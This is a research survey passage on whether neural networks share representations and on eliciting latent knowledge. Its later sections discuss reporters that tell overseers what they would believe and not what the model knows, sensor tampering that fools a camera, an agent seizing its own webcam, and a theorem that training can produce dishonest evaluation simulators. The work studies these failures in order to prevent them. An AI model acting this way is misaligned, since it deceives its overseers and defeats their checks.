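| Tractor | 23 | 22 |

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of each picture's *k* closest pictures that are the same in both models, averaged over all the pictures. In both models, the cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbours, as are the car and truck, and the tractor's nearest neighbour is the truck. The overlap for *k* = 1 is therefore 1, while two unrelated models would average 0.25.

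Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the sizes of the gaps as well. First subtract each model's average, which gives −13, −12, 7, 8 and 10 for model A and −6, −5, −3, −2 and 16 for model B. Then, within each model, multiply the centred values of every pair of pictures to get a table of similarities. (If a model gives each picture a list of numbers, multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the products.) With *A*ᵢⱼ and *B*ᵢⱼ for the entries in the two tables,

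CKA = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ*B*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *A*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *B*ᵢⱼ²).

The score is 1 if one table is a scaled copy of the other. When each picture has only one number, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two columns, which here is 261² / (526 × 330), or about 0.39.

CKA is low because the wide gap in model A is between animals and vehicles, while in model B it is between the tractor and everything else. Nearest-neighbour overlap does not detect this difference, since the truck is the tractor's nearest neighbour however far away it is. With *k* = 2 the overlap falls to 0.8, because the dog is the second-nearest neighbour of both the car and the truck in model B.

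A linear probe could still identify the vehicles perfectly in either model, because every vehicle has a value above 2 and every animal has a value below it. A low CKA therefore doesn't show that model B lacks the concept of a vehicle.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph and a caption are like two shadows of the same scene, so models that learn enough from either kind of data should represent the scene similarly. Huh and colleagues expect larger models and more varied tasks to strengthen the trend. Task variety should matter because fewer representations work for many tasks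 than for one.

Huh and colleagues report that as vision and language models get larger, the distances between inputs in their representations become more similar. Their main evidence is nearest-neighbour overlap. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether pictures that were neighbours in a vision model had captions that were neighbours in a language model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with the same 1,024 pairs and found that a vision model and a language model shared 13.5 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. This overlap is far from complete, but it still needs an explanation because one model had learned only from images and the other only from text.

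Text models provide more striking evidence. A text-embedding model turns a passage into a list of several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Two such models usually encode the same passage in incompatible ways. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a system that learns to translate between two models' encodings without being given any passage in both. It treats each list as a point and matches the two sets of points by shape, much as one might match two unlabelled maps of a country by their crowded and empty areas.

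The system converts vectors from either model into a common space, and from there into the other model's space. Its training has four aims:

- A second network should be unable to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones.
- A vector converted into the common space and straight back should be unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other model's space and back should also be unchanged.
- Pairs of passages should keep their degree of similarity.

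Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages per model, with no passage used for both models, and tested it on batches of 8,192 new ones. They tried 20 translations among five models. In six of these, the vectors already matched almost perfectly without translation. In the other 14, untranslated vectors did no better than chance, but the translated vector was closest to the correct target 82 to 100 per cent of the time.

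The translators, which had learned from search queries and Wikipedia passages, did worse on unfamiliar material. On hospital records, one translator's success rate fell from 99 to 60 per cent and another's from 84 to 1 per cent. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. The results are still strong evidence that these models arrange ordinary text in nearly the same pattern. But the models all learned from human writing, so the common pattern may come from how people write as much as from the world they write about. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also points out that there is no consensus on what exactly the models would be converging on.

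### What calibration removes

Larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. One is width, the number of activations in a layer. If a layer has thousands of activations and researchers use only about a thousand inputs, the similarity tables of two unrelated models will partly match by chance, and the expected CKA rises with width. By contrast, the chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* inputs, whatever the width. The other is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper models have more chances of a high score, because two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

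To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so they no longer match the pictures, then rerun the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times and find the level τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score *s* then becomes (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ. If τ were 0.4, a CKA of 0.5 would shrink to 0.17.

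Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They describe this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours. They also note that finding little evidence of global convergence doesn't prove there is none. CKA was still positively correlated with the language model's ability after calibration.

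### Larger samples and finer distinctions

Koepke and colleagues doubted whether even the two models' nearest neighbours agree in detail. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may include things that hardly resemble it, because the set contains nothing closer. If both models' lists consist of whatever vehicles are available, the lists will match. In a much larger set, the vision model's nearest neighbours might be cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be captions that mention the same make of car.

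When Koepke and colleagues increased the set to 15 million pictures with captions, the overlap for *k* = 10 fell from 13.5 to 0.8 per cent. That is still far above chance, but the two models' nearest neighbours almost never matched. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still overlapped by between 35 and 62 per cent, so enlarging the set doesn't reduce every score to nearly zero. When *k* grew with the set so that it always covered the nearest 1 per cent, agreement between vision and language models held steady. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

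Newer language models that did better on reasoning tests than those in the original study did not show a correspondingly closer match to the vision model. But the original trend partly continued on two tests closer to predicting the next word.

Short captions might explain the missing agreement, since they leave out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini model write captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, but agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. Over all pairs of pictures, the correlation between a vision model's distances and a language model's reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the correlation between two vision models, compared with 77 to 85 per cent for pairs within a single class of object. This seems to conflict with the conclusion that vision and language models differ most in fine detail.

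### Which inputs are related, and how closely

Gröger and colleagues compared a local score that ignores distances with global scores that depend on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger's result could be due to either the change from local to global or the use of distances. To separate these explanations, the paper uses a global score that ignores distances. The score compares minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that join all the inputs with the smallest total length. Models A and B have the same tree, which links cat to dog, dog to car, car to truck, and truck to tractor, although the link from dog to car is 19 long in A and 2 in B.

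On the same 204 pairings, the overlap between trees remained after calibration and generally rose with the size of the models. You et al. then gave each shared link less weight the more the models disagreed about its length. The local and global scores both kept over 80 per cent of their value under a tolerant setting, but less than 6 per cent under one a hundred times stricter, which also made the trend with size much weaker. In their view, models agree about which inputs are related on both small and large scales, but much less about distances.

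Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these disputes arise because the studies use criteria of different strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Agreement on all distances guarantees agreement on their order, which in turn guarantees the same nearest neighbours and the same spanning tree, but neither of these guarantees the other. Shi and colleagues call their view the lattice hypothesis, after the mathematical term for this kind of arrangement. The Platonic hypothesis predicts agreement on the strongest criterion, but its main evidence is agreement on one of the weakest, nearest-neighbour overlap. For example, stretching the distances without changing their order would keep every point's nearest neighbours the same but could lower CKA.

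This framework changes how to read each of the other results. A spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the five-picture example, three of the tree's four links are of this kind, and only the link from dog to car gives information about the larger layout. For the vision and language models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that both trees shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score, and Shi and colleagues did not establish a trend with size in the remaining links. The evidence that You and colleagues present for global agreement is therefore weaker than it looks.

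The collapse that Koepke and colleagues found is at least partly an effect of scale, because an input's ten nearest neighbors are much closer to it in a larger set. Both teams agree that the score is roughly stable when *k* grows with the set. The collapse shows that the models fail a finer test, but they still pass the coarser one.

Shi and colleagues also question the calibration. The chance level of the highest score across layers rises with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses, so subtracting it can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from each model on its own. When they calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either in the middle of the network or at the end, the trend with size kept its original direction. This removes much of the evidence against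 global convergence but does not establish that it happens.

The lattice hypothesis also covers training. Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simple mathematical model, two learners with different training objectives come to agree on the order of distances but not on the distances themselves. Several of their predictions failed on trained networks that didn't meet the theorem's conditions, so this part of the hypothesis has less support.

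### Umwelten and agreement with people

Models can have similar representations without sharing human concepts. The image classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues tested picked up many of the same faint patterns, which people can't see. The networks that added numbers by representing them as points on circles resembled one another more than they resembled a person doing addition. Large models also learn from overlapping collections of text and images and share many design features, so their representations can be similar for reasons unrelated to human concepts.

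*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) argues against researchers who extend the idea of convergence to brains. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet markings on flowers that people can't, and don't see red. The paper proposes that systems have similar representations to the extent that they face similar constraints, such as senses, goals, energy supply and experience. A network's constraints include its architecture, data and training objective.

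If there is one best representation, systems that depart from it should each do so in their own haphazard way, as imperfect approximations. The Umwelt hypothesis instead predicts systematic differences that suit each system's circumstances. Bosch and colleagues point to differences between the senses of different species, lasting differences between speakers of different languages, and many image networks' preference for texture over shape. They also cite the finding that more accurate vision models are no longer better at predicting brain activity.

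A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that it concerns systems with abundant data and capacity, which bees lack. Bosch and colleagues doubt that a bigger brain and more experience would give a bee human representations, but no one has done the experiment. Their own hypothesis is also hard to refute, because once two systems are found to agree, researchers can usually find some constraint they share. Bosch and colleagues even allow that some representations may be universal, such as those of solid obstacles, which a bat detects by echoes and a person by sight. Their hypothesis is easier to test when researchers change one constraint and predict the effect. For example, training on stylised pictures made a network rely on shape much as people do, which is the kind of result the hypothesis predicts.

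### When a match means nothing

The scores so far compare relations that researchers chose beforehand. But two systems may encode the same concept very differently, so researchers often search for a mapping that makes the encodings match. If they allow enough kinds of mapping, they will always find one.

Philosophers met this problem long before neural networks. Bertrand Russell held that science reveals only the structure of reality, a view that *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) connects to current debates about networks. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected that knowing only this structure would tell us almost nothing. For example, we can name five coins on a table after the five pictures and call two coins "close" if model A puts those two pictures close together. The coins then have model A's structure wherever they lie, and any five objects would work as well.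 So the claim that some relation among the coins has this structure means only that there are enough coins. The claim becomes informative if we specify the relation first, for example as distance in centimetres.

Putnam used a similar idea in the late 1970s in his model-theoretic argument. The argument concerns a consistent theory that agrees with every observation anyone could make. A result in logic implies that, if the world contains enough things, we can assign things to the theory's words so that all its sentences are true. If words refer to whatever makes the theory true, such a theory can't be false, and many different assignments are equally correct.

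One reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause us to use the word. Putnam answered that "cause" is another word in the theory, and is just as open to reinterpretation. David Lewis objected in 1984 that this misses the point of the reply, because the causal connection itself is supposed to fix reference, not the truth of a sentence about causes. Lewis himself thought that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others, which rules out most of the strange assignments. Whoever is right, an interpreter with complete freedom could read a network's states as true statements about almost anything. The interpretation must be constrained by something besides fit, such as what causes the states or how the network uses them.

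In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) raise a problem for the Platonic hypothesis like the one about Dretske's magnetic bacteria. If a state in a network becomes active for dogs, and also for horses in poor light, its activity alone doesn't settle what it represents. A second network with the same pattern of activity would get a high similarity score whatever the state represents. They think researchers need to examine how later parts of a network use a state before deciding what it represents.

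### Mapping a network to an algorithm

Interventions test how a network uses its internal states. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that these tests don't help if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

One task uses stories in which two people, such as Juana and Kristi, find something and one of them gives it to the other. The network has to predict who receives it. A simple algorithm for this task records whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test whether the network follows this algorithm, researchers look for a reversible map that converts its activations into new variables, one group of which should hold the algorithm's record. They replace that group's values with those from a different story, convert all the variables back into activations, and let the network finish. The map succeeds if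 the network gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

Sutter and colleagues proved that a perfect map exists for any algorithm that solves the task and any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
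- The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild for large language models. Roughly, because every input produces distinct activations, the map can recover the inputs, compute the algorithm's answer, and set activations that produce that answer. The map itself is computing the answer, much as a powerful probe could find Ben's lines in Ana's list of digits.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples. But Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps that were right on essentially all the test stories, even for networks with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the network had learned to identify the recipient. In another task, flexible maps for a random network were right more than 80 per cent of the time.

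A successful linear map is better evidence of similarity than a complicated one, particularly if the same kind of map fails on an untrained network. But relying on linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and they may store some of it in a nonlinear form. In Othello-GPT, linear probes for black and white discs failed even though the network represented the board. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

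### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Even linear maps can be too flexible when researchers compare models with people. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) examined a common method for predicting people's choices in the odd-one-out task. The method uses millions of human answers to fit a linear transformation, which it applies to a vision model's representation of each picture. Several of the 20 models they tested came close to the best score that the variation between people allows, and no model was significantly better than all the others.

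To find out whether the method could identify the right model at all, Avitan and Golan simulated experiments in which they knew the truth. They let one of the fitted models take the place of people and generated answers from it, with about as much variation as real answers have. Then all 20 models, including the one behind the answers, started again from their original representations and competed to predict them. The true model should have won every time. With a few thousand answers, it won less than 20 per cent of the time, and with 100,000, less than half. Even with 4.2 million answers, its success rate stayed below 80 per cent. (Guessing would give 5 per cent.)

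The errors were systematic. One model often predicted the answers best even when another had produced them, and models whose representations had changed most during fitting were harder to identify. Restricting the transformation made the models easier to tell apart but worsened their predictions of human choices. Studies of real people are harder still, because none of the candidate models is a human mind. The model that best predicts people's choices after fitting may therefore not be the one whose representations of objects are most like theirs.

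### Testing for a shared interpretation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks have the same interpretation without specifying the algorithm. They count two networks as having the same interpretation if every network that carries out one's procedure also carries out the other's. To approximate this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its performance on the task. They then use a measure based on linear transformations to check whether a network is more similar to its own variants than to the other network. The score is near 1 if its own variants are closer only about half the time, and 0 if they are always closer.

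They first tried this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were more than 96 per cent accurate, so their answers hardly distinguished them. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting procedure averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected how closely related the procedures were.

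Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found that the families use different mechanisms. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. The Pythia models matched one another despite large differences in size, which suggests that researchers could sometimes study a small model to learn how a larger one works.

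To run the test, researchers need to know which parts of a network matter for the task, which is difficult to establish in large models. They also need to access and alter the internal states of both systems, so they can't use the test to compare a network directly with a person. They could instead write a network that follows a proposed human procedure, as Sun and Toneva did for sorting and counting, and compare a trained model with that. The value of the result would depend on how accurately the procedure describes the way people do the task.

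## What shared or alien concepts mean for eliciting latent knowledge

Shared concepts make eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) easier, but they don't solve the problem. People who use a model usually need the answer to a particular question, such as whether a plan has a side effect they can't see, and seldom need to know whether the model's whole procedure matches their own. They can ask the model, but its answer may be false. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that a language model learns to continue human writing, and people often write false things, so the most likely continuation isn't always the true one.

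### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for anyone to work out how to operate them all. The system therefore relies on a predictor, a network that uses recent camera images and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

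Some of those actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or alter the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond. The video would show no sign of the theft, but to predict it correctly, the predictor would have to account for the tampering, so information about the theft must be somewhere in its computation. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, though a capable enough system might find actions that fool all of them.

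Developers could add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", but they can train it only on scenarios simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in training. A direct translator answers from what the predictor represents about the world. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

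| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and hangs up a picture of it | The diamond, and one edge of the picture | No | No |
| A thief takes it and alters the camera's software | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first three scenarios correctly, and both reporters get them right. The reporters differ only when the thief alters the software. If that scenario ended up in the training data, people would label it "yes" based on the video, and training would favour the human simulator.

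Without defining knowledge formally, Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if it is clearly wrong about something concrete and the model evidently used the truth. A predictor that gets the video right because its computation tracks the tampering meets the second condition.

### Two maps between world models

To state the difference between the reporters exactly, let *s* be a possible course of events in a person's model of the world, such as "a thief took the diamond". *P*(*s*) is the probability of *s*, and *O*(*s*) is what the camera would show if *s* happened. The predictor's model has its own courses of events, *s*′, and *O*′(*s*′) is what the camera would show for each. Both models describe the same images, but *s*′ might list the contents of every point in space, while *s* lists diamonds, thieves and cameras.

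The direct translator uses a map *c* that turns each *s*′ into the corresponding *s*. To find out where the diamond is, *c* could go through the points in space, pick out those that contain diamond, and check whether they lie inside the vault. The human simulator uses a different map, *d*, which runs through the images:

*d*(*s*′) = *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *O*′(*s*′)).

*d* takes the predictor's course of events, computes what the camera would show, and returns what a person would believe after seeing it. If a person thinks that one in a thousand videos of the diamond is a perfect fake, *d* gives a probability of 99.9 per cent that the diamond is there, whether or not it is. *d* discards everything in *s*′ that leaves no trace in the images, including the altered software.

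The maps also respond differently to small changes. If a thief's picture slips a few centimetres and its edge comes into view, *d* switches from "safe" to "stolen", although almost nothing about the theft has changed, while *c* gives "stolen" both times. Developers might therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply between nearly identical situations. But they would need to know which of the predictor's states are nearly identical, which is hard to judge without already having *c*. Christiano and colleagues add that a reporter could learn to give answers that look consistent to the people checking them.

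### Why alien concepts can favour the wrong reporter

Training methods often favour simple solutions, so it matters which map takes less to specify. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason from video to conclusions, while a direct translator needs a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The definition of a diamond is short if the predictor already has something close to that concept, but could be very long if it doesn't.

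Suppose, for illustration, that it takes ten million numbers to specify the human model. If the predictor divides the world much as people do, the map *c* might take one million, and a penalty on size would favour the direct translator. If the predictor works with fields, *c* would have to build atoms from fields, molecules from atoms and solid objects from molecules, and might take a hundred million. The human simulator would still need only ten million, because it reads only the predicted video. So an ontology mismatch can make the direct translator larger, but the human simulator is available whatever concepts the predictor uses.

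Christiano and colleagues think a tidy mismatch between objects and fields is unlikely in practice. They worry more about messy mismatches, where the predictor's variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human concepts and have no short description.

A limit on computing time looks more promising than a limit on size. The predictor has already computed what happened, so a direct translator may only have to look it up, while a human simulator must infer it from the video. But a lookup in an enormous predictor can also take a lot of computation, and the training questions may not require much inference. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether cleverly chosen harder questions could give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

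They also consider penalising a reporter for relying on results that the predictor reaches late. A theft happens before the video that hides it, so a direct translator could stop reading earlier than a human simulator. Their counterexample is a thief who alters the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the thief controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still undecided. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point answers early but may be wrong.

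Better training data would help up to a point. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result truthfully. If the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that people could think of, the operator might exploit one that the observers don't check. Training would then penalize a reporter that imitates the observers. A reporter that checks all 100 would pass, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but a network may learn regularities faster than anyone can explain them.

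Each of these counterexamples describes a predictor for which a method would fail. None of them shows how often real predictors are like that.

### Earlier work on ontology identification

Ontology identification means finding which parts of a model's internal world model correspond to given human concepts. Researchers first studied it as a problem about goals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) observed that an agent's goal may refer to things in its ontology. If the agent replaces that ontology with a better one, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning, and the agent can't plan until something settles what the goal now refers to. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis and looked for procedures to resolve it. Christiano and colleagues describe one procedure as based on bisimulation, which matches states of two models so that matched states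 lead to matched states. They think it fails in the worst case for much the same reasons as their own proposals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's tutorial *ontology identification* poses the problem of writing a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because it seems easy to define, as carbon atoms that each bond to four others. If the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, they might write the goal in terms of carbon atoms as basic objects. An agent that discovers nuclear physics and quantum mechanics will have a model in which carbon atoms are no longer basic, and the original goal may not refer to anything in that model. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds wouldn't help. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, another version of the tutorial, points out that the agent could seize control of its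 own webcam and show itself pictures of them.

That webcam raises the same difficulty as the camera in the vault, though the settings differ. De Blanc and Yudkowsky considered agents whose ontology changes while their goal should stay the same. Christiano and colleagues considered a predictor already trained by gradient descent, and wanted answers to questions about it that people could use to choose between plans. They set aside most of the borderline cases that had interested earlier writers. They were unsure how much of ELK's remaining difficulty comes from ontology identification, and mentioned 50 per cent and 5 per cent as possibilities.

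### An impossibility theorem for training on behaviour

Friedl and colleagues have since proved that one broad class of training methods can't guarantee an honest reporter. They represent the environment as a diagram of variables and the causal links between them, and assume the agent has a similar diagram of its own. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's real value, and honest if it gives the value that the agent's own model makes most probable. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report can make an honest call that isn't truthful.

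The theorem concerns an evaluator, which may be a person or an automated check, that rewards answers according to its own best guess. It makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator is always right under the training conditions.
- It is wrong under some other conditions.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, so that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

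Training may therefore produce an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer the evaluator would believe, instead of an honest agent. A human simulator is the special case in which the evaluator is human.

The proof compares an objective that rewards the answer most likely to be true with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so the same behaviour is optimal for both. Outside training, the evaluator errs in at least one condition, where the two objectives require different answers. An agent that always pursues agreement with the evaluator is therefore optimal in training but dishonest in that condition. An indifferent training strategy could produce that agent.

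For example, suppose engineers train a model to say whether programs are correct, using only programs simple enough for them to label without error. The model might learn to detect bugs in general, or only bugs that an engineer would notice. These two policies give different answers when a program's only bug is too subtle for an engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions on the environment, every agent that performs optimally is dishonest if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. For example, an engineer who always approves programs with one type of bug is in effect rewarding the model for calling them correct.

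The theorem about perfect feedback shows that training *may* go wrong, but it gives no probability. Its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that training is indifferent, so the practical question is whether real training is indifferent. It probably isn't, since gradient descent favours some solutions over others, but nobody has shown that it reliably favours honest ones. Developers could also remove the indifference by basing part of the feedback on the agent's internal states. The theorem doesn't cover methods that use such evidence to prefer honest agents.

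Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. The program checker in the example could have the same concept of a correct program as the engineers and still report what an engineer would believe. Sharing an ontology is therefore not enough to solve ELK. It may mean that honest answers take less computation and are easier to check against the model's internals, but it doesn't ensure that the model gives them.

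### Planning for the worst or relying on natural concepts

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works however the predictor represents the world. They search for one by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a possible predictor that defeats it. The breaker doesn't have to show that such a predictor is likely. They are this strict because a method suited to today's models could stop working soon after models surpass people, perhaps with little warning and little time to find another. They also find it quicker to test ideas on paper than to build them. Christiano put the chance that a method exists that works even in the worst case at about 50 per cent.

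This approach is good at finding hidden assumptions, but it may reject methods that would work on every model anyone actually builds. Christiano and colleagues recognise this. If they had to use a powerful system at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and distrust any plan if even one of them reported tampering. A human simulator usually errs by reporting that all is well, so even a single report of tampering deserves attention. The method fails if no reporter is a direct translator in the case that matters, or if training has rewarded some of them for reporting tampering.

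Researchers who rely on natural abstractions expect translation to be fairly easy, because they think the structure of the world leads any good predictor to roughly the concepts that people use. This view gets some support from the theorem about natural latents, for concepts that meet the theorem's conditions, and from vec2vec's success in translating between text models.

The evidence for shared concepts is weakest in unfamiliar situations, where ELK most depends on it. KataGo judged the safety of groups well until it faced ring-shaped groups, and skilful tampering with a camera may be just as unfamiliar to a predictor. Better concepts also wouldn't solve the problem that a model trained on human writing probably represents what people believe as well as what is true. A reporter could read off either, so the human simulator becomes simple for the same reason as the direct translator.

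### Asking only about what people need to know

A less ambitious aim is to elicit only facts that people already have the concepts to ask about, and only where the right answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. Christiano and colleagues call this narrow elicitation. The model must distinguish the ordinary explanation of what people see from an abnormal one, but it doesn't have to explain new physics.

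Suppose a model describes the world as constantly changing fields, with nothing that persists, and someone asks whether a chair is the same one they sat on a minute ago. The model should still answer yes, because "the same chair" is the person's explanation of why the chair looks unchanged. But if someone has secretly replaced the chair with a copy chosen to look the same, that choice is why it looks unchanged, and the person's explanation is wrong whatever one thinks about identity over time.

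The test also works for partly mistaken concepts. Suppose people believe that miasma (bad air) causes flu, while the model represents viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the model's answer should be that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern people use the word for. If a poisoner went down the guest list, the answer should be no, even though the pattern of illness looks similar. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries here are fuzzy.

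"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that narrow elicitation might be enough for safety. If people can tell that they are alive, well and free to go on learning, they can leave harder questions to their wiser future selves. On this view, an event that nobody understands matters only if it eventually has consequences that people do understand.

The difficult cases are those whose consequences build up slowly. For example, microscopic machines might slightly bias people's decisions. Each decision would look like an ordinary whim, so asking about any single one would reveal nothing. Over thousands of decisions, though, the bias would favour some outcome, and people could ask about that outcome without knowing what the machines are. A model that had planned the bias, or could prevent it, would need some representation of the outcome. If no model had foreseen the bias, it would be harder to discover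 by asking.

### Interpretations that come too cheaply

One objection from logic is that honest translation is too easy to achieve. Training selects for an interpretation of the predictor's states that makes people's answers true, but as in Putnam's model-theoretic argument, a great many interpretations may do this. One might pair the word "diamond" with the predictor's representation of eggs and adjust the meaning of every other word to fit.

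More data will eliminate readings that fit by accident, but not a reporter that constructs a reading to fit its answers. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in ordinary first-order logic is true under some interpretation, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. A reporter could learn to do something similar, predicting what people would say and then finding a reading of the predictor's states that makes the prediction true. It would be translating in a formal sense, but it would give the same answers as a human simulator.

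According to this objection, developers could identify the right reading in only two ways. They could check answers against the world, which for questions beyond human knowledge means automating science. Or they could check how the predictor forms and uses its states, which means automating interpretability, the study of networks' inner workings. On this view, interpretability is the better option, because users want to know what the predictor has concluded, and a system that investigates the vault independently can't tell them that. An honest reporter should give the predictor's conclusion even when it is mistaken.

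One proposal is to train the reporter to imitate interpretability experts, beginning with small parts of the network and working up to the whole. The experts would follow the network throughout its training and record when each representation first appeared. The origin of a network's state might help show what it represents, just as the name "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers learned it from them. The reporter would copy any systematic errors the experts made, and tracking a large network this way would be very expensive.

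Sutter and colleagues' maps for random networks support the warning about flexible readings, but the objection overstates the choice between science and interpretability. Christiano and colleagues regard training a reporter and interpreting a network as closely related, because both need a rule for choosing between rival readings when human concepts are complicated functions of the network's states. The approach they found most exciting was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room now to be there a minute later. A direct translator's answers should follow this pattern because the predictor's own states do, while a human simulator's answers follow it because the simulator searches for a story that people would accept. Christiano and colleagues didn't know how to define such reasons precisely enough to use them in training.

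### Can a reporter extend itself without limit?

A different argument gives reason to doubt that any automatic method could identify human concepts safely. Suppose a method takes a predictor and some easy cases that people have labelled, and produces a reporter that never classifies the diamond as safe when it isn't. Suppose the reporter also correctly classifies the diamond as safe in at least one case that people couldn't label. Developers could add that case to the easy ones and run the method again with a new predictor. If they could always find a predictor that supported another step, the process could stop only when no cases were left. They would then have a reporter that was right about every case, even though people had labelled only the easy ones.

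This seems unlikely to be possible, because how a concept extends to strange cases depends partly on what people want it for. Suppose a machine turns a diamond into its mirror image, atom by atom. Its owner wouldn't mind and would say the diamond is still there. If a robotic surgeon did the same to a dog, every organ might look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use ordinary food. Labels from ordinary surgery would not mention mirror images, and someone who knew no chemistry wouldn't think to ask about them. So it is unclear how a method could learn from such labels that this change is harmless for diamonds and fatal for dogs. Proponents of this argument conclude that automatic methods with both guarantees probably can't exist, though they didn't find a formal contradiction.

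Critics reply that the process might continue forever without covering every case. For instance, a method that classifies essays of up to 100,000 characters could be extended to essays with one extra blank space at the end, then two, then three, and never reach a longer essay without trailing blanks. They also object that the argument assumes developers can always find a suitable predictor, which becomes less plausible as the cases become stranger.

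Another reply is that repetition can't create information, because labels that a method infers from the original cases add nothing to what those cases already implied. The argument's defenders agree and say this is why the result is so odd. They want to know how far the original cases could support correct answers.

A method that learns from examples also can't reasonably be expected to be completely safe. If each step has an independent 99 per cent chance of adding only correct labels, the chance that 100 steps all do so is about 37 per cent. A realistic guarantee would therefore weaken as the reporter moved further from the original cases, and the paradox would fade.

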